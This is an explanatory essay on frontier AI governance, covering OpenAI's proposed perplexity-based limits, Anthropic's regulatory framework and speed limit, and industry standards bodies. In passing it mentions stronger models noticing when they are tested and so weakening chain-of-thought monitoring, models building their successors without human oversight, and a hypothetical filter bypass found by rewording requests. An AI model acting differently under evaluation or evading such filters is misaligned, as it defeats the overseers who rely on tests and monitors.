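The same number measures how well a model can compress text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token's negative log-probability, in base 2, is the smallest number of bits needed to store it for someone who has the same model, so a model that predicts better needs fewer bits. Pachocki thinks progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities, because the other methods that companies use mostly draw on what a model learned in pretraining. If so, a limit on compression would also cover abilities that nobody has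 thought to test for.

OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Stanciuc gives the highest and lowest levels. The last column of the table shows each score as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
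|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| OpenAI's newest models | under 0.80 | over 45% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Much of what AI can do appeared between the first row and the second, though these differences look small. Stanciuc lists fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety arguments before anyone uses one.

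That could be soon. Cotra and Denain estimate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A model at 0.80 would take more than four years to reach 0.70 at the older rate, but about eight months at the newer one. This is a rough projection from a short period, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the scores might explain the faster decline. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

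Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He did not propose forbidding models below 0.70. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods to work less well on stronger models, which are better at noticing when they are being tested. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

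According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman say that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a company has to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In the same post, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so its leaders see the limits as conditions for continuing development rather than as a permanent stop.

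### One passage, two scores

A common limit needs a measure that works the same way for every company, and log-perplexity per token does not, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 120 for each. If company A's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and company B's splits it into 175, their log-perplexities per token are about 0.92 and 0.69.

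| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-probability | 120 | 120 |
| Number of tokens | 130 | 175 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Company B's model seems far more advanced, although both models gave the whole passage the same probability. The gap is about as large as all the progress OpenAI has published since GPT-3.5. If the limit were 0.70, company B would have to stop while company A could carry on for a long time.

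Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allows an adjustment, but thought a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needed one.

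The arithmetic is easy to fix. If the passage has 600 characters, both models score 120 ÷ 600 = 0.20 per character, however they split it. A shared set of test passages is harder to arrange. A rival can't calculate a score on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and once the text has circulated, a company could train on it and improve its score without making its model more capable. A party that all the companies trust would probably have to keep the test text secret and run the measurements.

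### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Log-perplexity measures only pretraining. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model much more useful without improving its score. thezvi points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A cap at GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

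Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the size of this gap. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting for differences in tokens, he compared their log-perplexity with their scores on an index that combines many ability tests. Among models with equal log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

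Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, but the conclusion assumes that the result also holds for the largest companies' closed models, and he is unsure that it does. Companies under a cap would also have a strong incentive to spend more on later training, which could reduce the slowdown.

Companies could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could easily make its score worse without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Even if nobody cheats, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure does not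 always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident each one is. A limit with so much money at stake would therefore need more than one measure, though this does not mean that OpenAI's scores are misleading.

Stein-Perlman's more basic objection was that researchers would keep finding better methods even if no company trained a model beyond the limit, and progress could jump once the limit was lifted or someone stole the methods. He would rather cap computing power, or require companies to wait before putting new models to use.

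### What OpenAI left open

Pachocki, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Constantin notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply. Each of these questions would be hard to settle by agreement. A company close to the proposed number would want a lower one (lower scores mean stronger models), while its rivals might be happy to see it stop. A company that doubts the checks has little reason to stop first. If scores keep falling as fast as they did in 2026, a year of negotiation could use up most of the margin the limit was supposed to protect.

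Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right as a description of what OpenAI had promised by the end of November, because a limit without a number can't stop anything. It is less fair to what OpenAI had done, which was to give its rivals useful information about its own progress and to state a principle that people can now hold it to. A first proposal for a common rule may have to leave the number open if the other companies are to help choose it.

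Altman and Brockman also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is somewhat at odds with a plan for companies to agree on limits among themselves. The two are compatible if companies set early limits and the public later decides on the final one, but OpenAI did not say how the public would do that or when companies would have to hand over the decision.

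### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf doubts that any of these arrangements can work while companies are in charge, because he doesn't think a company's caution can be kept in line with its interests. He accepts that Amodei's worry about AI is genuine, but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it didn't lead Amodei to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which already runs the tests Amodei would require of everyone, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

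Outside auditors don't reassure Karpf either. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and argues that the industry will capture its monitors unless a government stands behind them. This objection applies to the third layer of the White House accord. Karpf would prefer existing authorities to use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

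The best reply is that a company's interests can change. If researchers refuse to join a reckless company and customers avoid it, caution becomes profitable, and nobody has to rely on the chief executive's conscience. The race to the top is supposed to achieve this. A rule can also be good even if it suits the company proposing it, just as seat belts were a good idea whether or not they helped the carmaker that introduced them. A better test is whether a company accepts costs that it could have avoided. Amodei has since delayed Anthropic's next model, and Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman's decision is close to what Karpf had asked of Amodei, though Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

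This reply works well for practices that require little sacrifice and impress people, such as publishing risk reports or letting outsiders examine a model. It works much less well for a limit that would make a company lose its lead, because a better reputation with job candidates is unlikely to make up for losing the market. OpenAI more or less concedes this by arguing that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. But if the companies write the shared rules, Karpf's worry applies again in a new form. The obvious version of OpenAI's measure would have stopped Anthropic first, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that was an oversight or whether somebody had noticed the advantage. Amodei no longer relies on example alone, and now wants Congress to make the central rules binding on every frontier company, including his own.

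## The case for government deciding

Much of the case for government control rests on the fact that a company can limit its own AI development, but only a legislature can also limit its rivals. Supporters add that voters can replace a government, and that only the state can force a company to hand over evidence and punish it for lying.

### One defector is enough

Amodei now uses this argument against relying on his own industry. He writes that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely, a single company that does not can endanger the public (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

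A promise among AI companies may fail even if each company will probably keep it. Suppose five companies build frontier models, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a costly promise for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice their decisions are connected, because each company has less reason to keep the promise once a rival has broken it.

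A company that keeps such a promise alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay uses up much of a typical lead. If a law makes every company wait, the careful ones don't fall behind the others. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* predicts that without enforceable standards for everyone, there will be a "race to the bottom", in which some companies cut corners and society bears the damage.

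But an American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer. Amodei would slow Chinese companies by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping their remote use of American datacenters, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that this gives enough time. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

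In a sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Koonin argues that no country can control by itself what AI is able to do, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy computing power. Koonin thinks people wrongly infer from governments' ability to regulate the use of AI that they can also regulate its development. This is a good reason not to expect a national law to keep an ability out of the world forever. It is a weaker argument against a law that delays the development of the most capable models, because few companies can afford to train them and most of those companies are American.

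### Answering to the people at risk

Tom Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026), he stressed the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, a critique of the Trump administration's plan, he writes that "Power does not regulate itself." He asks whether the people who wield AI's power will write its rules, or whether democratic institutions that answer to the public will. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

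Even if a company chose a better limit than Congress would, it wouldn't be accountable to the people its mistakes would harm, because they can't vote out its board. When an interviewer asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei who had elected him and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," Fortune (2025) reported.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 show roughly how democratic accountability can work. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had made clear they were unhappy about AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader promised to make AI a top priority. But an election is a crude way to hold a government accountable on AI, since each voter has one ballot for AI, taxes and everything else. People in other countries bear many of the same risks and can't vote in American elections.

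Connor Leahy, who co-founded the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, argued in 2024 that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions about AI that concern the whole of society. He compared them with oil companies, according to *Asking Big Tech to police AI* (Pringle, 2024). Leahy said it isn't oil companies' job to solve climate change, and that governments should stop them from causing it or at least make them pay to clean up afterwards.

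Making companies pay for damage afterwards works only if they can afford it, which is doubtful for the worst AI risks, so the climate comparison mainly supports prevention. But governments have known about climate change for decades, and global emissions have still risen for most of that time. Leahy may be right that prevention is the job of governments, but they may not do it.

### Compelling and punishing

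An outside tester who works with a company's permission sees what the company agrees to show. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei for comparing such testers with bank supervisors. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's June essay, proposes some of those penalties. It would prohibit intentionally false or misleading statements about safety tests. A company that skipped a required test would face fines that rise with repeated violations and with its worldwide revenue. Employees could report dangers to the government, and no contract could forbid it. In 2024, staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained about confidentiality agreements, and this protection would address much of their complaint.

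### Amodei's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Models above a threshold of computing power would go through mandatory outside tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

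Anthropic proposes rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The rules would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt most startups and universities. Computing power is easy to count but is an imperfect sign of danger, because better methods let companies build equally capable models with less of it. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense.

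The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The company hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

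The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic lists several protections against political favouritism and leaves legislators to choose among them. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a company could appeal quickly to a court. The agency might also lose the right to act on its own opinion of how dangerous a model is. An official who disliked a chatbot's politics would then have no legal ground for blocking it.

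Anthropic's framework would require less than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must certify a type of airliner before it carries passengers, but none of Anthropic's recommended rules requires every model to be approved before release. A company would publish its test results when it releases a model, and the agency could step in, including by blocking the model, if it found a violation.

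### Five principles and a speed limit

In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, and Stanton summarise them:

- **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
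- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test each model. The government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
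- **Pacing.** A company can't train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power over training and internal use is new. In June, Amodei had asked only for a power to block or deter deployment, so a company could still have kept a dangerous model in-house and used it to build a stronger one.

The speed limit deals with recursive self-improvement, which Amodei describes as a spectrum in a passage that Lifland quotes. At one end, AI companies have long used models for dull jobs such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model might build its successor, which builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and may soon be possible, so the law needs a line somewhere in between.

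He would draw it with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Suppose a company's researchers work with model A, and the company finishes training the much stronger model B on June 1. With a 60-day wait, they can't use B to make future models more capable until July 31, though they can continue their research with A. The wait repeats with each new generation, so the lost time adds up. It also gives people two months to examine B before it influences its successor.

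Lifland estimated how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. The figures are medians from a very uncertain model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary rule) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (proposed law) | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

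The figures for the proposed law assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones. To prevent that, a regulator would have to count the small advances together. Even then, a delay of a few months is short if making superintelligence safe takes years, as Lifland expects.

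Lifland also disagrees with the fifth principle and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge whether safety has kept up with ability.

### One model, from training to decision

Imagine a company called Alder that earns $3 billion a year from AI. It plans to train a model called Heron using 4 × 10²⁶ operations, forty times Anthropic's threshold. Suppose Congress has combined the June framework with the November principles.

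Alder assesses the risks before training starts on March 1. The embedded evaluators check whether the company protects Heron's weights as it describes. Training ends on June 1 and the waiting period begins. Alder may test Heron but may not use it to make future models more capable.

The tests show that Heron can help a novice with several steps in making a biological weapon. Alder trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and concludes that the remaining risk is low. A licensed evaluator then receives the unredacted risk report, access to Heron, and reasonable answers to its questions. It finds that simply rewording a request often gets past the filter. In its published review, the evaluator calls the risk significant.

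The agency now has legal grounds to act. If Congress has chosen the version with courts, the agency sues to stop the release, and a judge hears both sides on whether the filter works. Alder will probably find it quicker to repair the filter and ask for another test. If the evaluator is satisfied, Alder can release Heron with a summary of its tests. Alder must then report any critical safety incident within 15 days and publish a new risk report at least every six months.

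The evaluator might instead agree with Alder while the agency's own scientists are alarmed. Under the strictest of Anthropic's protections, the agency can't act on its own assessment and can only argue that the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. If the evaluator had all four, Heron goes on sale, and a private organisation has in effect made the government's decision.

Congress could leave that protection out, but the agency would then have the wide discretion that Amodei wants to avoid. By contrast, ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* insists that government must always keep the authority to act when private assessors fail. A legislator who fears a missed catastrophe more than a politically motivated ban should probably agree with ARI.

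### Disclosure in the states, stronger powers in Europe

The state laws passed so far are less strict than what Amodei calls for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires a state official to approve a model before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which is trivial for a company that earns billions.

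Disclosure can still change how a company behaves, because lying about a published policy becomes an offence and outsiders can compare the policy with what the company does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. These laws therefore mostly stop companies from quietly abandoning those practices.

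The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct control. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If skipping a safeguard would earn the company €2 billion, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, but losing the European market might.

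Market restrictions do little about a model that never goes on sale. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A rule about deployment alone would therefore not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, which is the use that worries Amodei most.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask for

Other companies have asked for government rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) recounts that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed him within days.

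| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator requested in 2023 | A new agency for the most capable AI | A digital regulatory agency |
| Powers requested in 2023 | Granting and withdrawing licences, enforcing safety standards | Smith echoed Altman's call |
| Position in 2026 | Mandatory national rules, tests through an existing federal office, and federal law that overrides state law | Chief executive Satya Nadella quickly endorsed Amodei's September call for pacing, according to Parekh |

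In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could stop a company by withdrawing its licence. OpenAI's later plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was weaker in one respect, because it left open whether that office could halt a release.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) also found that OpenAI's June blueprint described how federal law should override state law in far more detail than it described the tests, the danger thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress enacted the detailed part first, states would lose their powers before anyone had built the federal system to replace them. Anthropic has a milder version of the same problem, since it acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet.

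### Should federal law override state law?

President Trump has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with a federal law. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed attempt, a bipartisan 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override certain state AI laws and in return require frontier developers to report on their models and undergo third-party audits.

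The case for preemption is that a company trains one model for the whole country. Each state could set a different test, and the strictest large state might end up making policy for everybody. How much this matters depends on the rule. A company that has to report incidents within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can simply report everything within 72 hours. But if two states required incompatible safeguards, following the stricter rule would not satisfy both.

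Opponents answer that a weak federal law could be worse for the public than none. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Even then, Anthropic would let federal law override state law only on specific matters, such as catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators.

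In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he would accept broader federal preemption of state law on everyday subjects such as deepfakes and content labels. Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed every federal rule could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. Courts would then offer some protection against dangers that legislators had failed to foresee.

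### Do regulators know enough?

Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. Amodei takes this worry seriously. In a footnote to his June essay, he writes that under a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. His company, Anthropic, has seen this happen several times with its own safety policy, which is much easier to rewrite than a law.

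Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among millions of people applies less well to dangerous abilities. The company that built a model can find out whether it helps a novice make a pathogen, and a law can make the company share the answer. The government also needs people who understand the answer. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chair, thinks existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff to regulate AI, and wants a new, more agile agency (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*).

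Even excellent staff would have to decide how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit, and testing can't settle that. Lifland expects disputed judgment calls about blocking models, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still rather give government this power, despite the problems, than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. That seems right for the gravest risks, because companies have to make the same uncertain judgments and have money at stake. Hayek's objection is much stronger against a law that specifies in detail how companies must build a safe model.

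### Acting too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma is harder to answer. By the time a government knows what to regulate, the technology may be too established to control. Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws, such as those he supported in California, New York and Illinois, and writing binding rules later.

His own proposals show how quickly such rules can go out of date. His June framework called for a power to block deployment. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, and to impose the speed limit. He also expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but he doesn't want legislators to write those rules yet.

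An agency that can adjust its rules can react faster than Congress. Anthropic proposes that the agency review at least once a year which companies the law covers, and the November principles would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period. An agency could misuse this discretion, but requiring new legislation for each decision would make it slower to act.

They also have to pass the first law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, so supporters would need enough votes to override a veto. Parthasarathy was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate. If Cohen is right, the binding stage of Amodei's plan could come years after the evidence meant to prompt it.

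### When large companies write the rules

Several of the most detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI companies come from the companies themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued in September 2026 that a few Silicon Valley firms, which he called a cartel, were using fear to gain control over everyone else's rules. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them.

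Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable ratings of bonds, so it gave official status to three firms. It never published criteria that would let others qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The issuers of the bonds paid the firms that rated them, and the firms went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also notes that European carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for others to sell and service without their control.

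Amodei responded to similar accusations in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The revenue and spending thresholds support his claim because they exempt small rivals from the testing rules. A large company could still benefit if customers treated the government's tests as a seal of approval that exempt companies lacked.

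Gomez has a commercial interest here, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but the history he cites is still a useful check on Anthropic's framework. Anthropic would have the government publish standards for evaluators and help new ones get started, which the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do for rating firms. It also suggests that an agency could assign highly rated evaluators to companies at random and that a common fund could pay them. It presents these measures as options, however, and the basic requirement is that each developer engages at least one qualified evaluator. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as the bond issuers were. Congress could fix this by making random assignment and common funding compulsory.

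## The case that no single party should decide

A company can loosen limits it wrote for itself, and a government can exempt itself from the limits it sets for companies. If either one alone decides who may build and use the most powerful AI, it can keep the best models for its own purposes and withhold them from anyone who might resist. Supporters of divided authority therefore distrust both, because even a well-meaning decider will sometimes be tempted or mistaken, and by then nobody else may be strong enough to step in.

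### Power without accomplices

Rulers who seized power in the past needed many people to help them, and some of those people could refuse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will remove this obstacle. A fully automated drone army could carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. A surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which civil liberties law does not anticipate. Either could happen quickly or in secret, before a court or legislature reacted.

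Amodei would let the government use powerful AI but give other people ways to obstruct it. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and judges or a legal panel might have an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against Americans, or get around privacy protections by buying personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right would mean little if only the government had such models, so it is also an argument against a government monopoly.

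He has the same fear about companies. He cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or began to act like a state, and concludes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

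Critics think AI companies already have too much influence over the laws meant to restrain them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and welcomed the scrutiny, writing that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

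A company can also gain influence by deciding which dangers need new rules. Google proposes a special regulator for the national security risks of frontier models but would leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law, with some amendments. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem" by dividing the risks this way. Google's plan does cover jobs, privacy and children's safety, so the complaint is that Google is the one ranking the problems.

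Dividing authority protects people only if the parties have different interests. A company, an auditor it pays and an agency full of its former employees may act much like a single party even though they are formally separate.

### An industry body under government supervision

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would provide most of the new body's funding so that it could afford top researchers and enough computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

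The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. At first, companies would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

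Companies would help write the first tests and could then train their models to pass them. Hassabis therefore wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests and to update all the tests perhaps every quarter.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a similar organisation, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Google's plan relies more on companies to vouch for themselves.

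| | Hassabis's standards body | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The body, at first in consultation with companies | Each company writes its own framework until the FARO adopts common standards |
| Who checks | The body tests each frontier model, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside auditors check procedures once a year, and the company attests before each major release that it followed its framework |
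| Who enforces | Nobody at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market | The FARO, under a government agency with the final say |

Pielemeier and colleagues describe Google's plan as certification rather than a discretionary power to block. It would also let a company respond to an audit's findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Secrecy makes sense for findings that could help an attacker, but if the whole report is secret, the public can't tell a company that passed easily from one that failed and promised to improve.

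Hassabis's idea drew praise from Altman, Musk, Nadella and David Sacks, who thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled.

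### What FINRA's record suggests

Parts of FINRA's track record are discouraging. Some years ago it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but Kahn reports that it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public information on customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

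The evidence shows that an industry-funded regulator can have a formal power and not use it, so an AI standards body would need to publish how often it fails models, or at least how often it finds serious problems. The evidence can't show that a government agency would have been tougher. One year is also a short trial, and SLCG isn't a neutral observer because it advises firms that litigate over securities.

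Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that changing the board would be enough. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members, yet critics still worry that the public members' conflicts of interest shift over time. The three writers, two of whom have been senior AI officials in the US government, would instead divide the work by who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

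Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Companies now grant access one release at a time and can refuse it for the next, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

A standards body with early access to every company's best model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also know more than any one company about what AI can do, which is a problem for anyone worried about concentrated power. Separating the people who write standards from those who test models would reduce the danger somewhat, because fewer people would need to see everything.

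Bengio objected mainly to the voluntary stage. He accepted the practical case for starting that way, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the system's standards and a precise plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis says only that mandatory rules could follow quickly once the tests work. He doesn't say who would decide whether they work, and a company that dislikes the tests could keep finding faults in them.

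### Inspectors that compete for customers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed dividing the work differently in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits. Each AI company buys regulation from one of them, which writes the detailed rules and checks the company directly. The government checks whether each regulator achieves the required outcomes, and one that doesn't could lose its licence.

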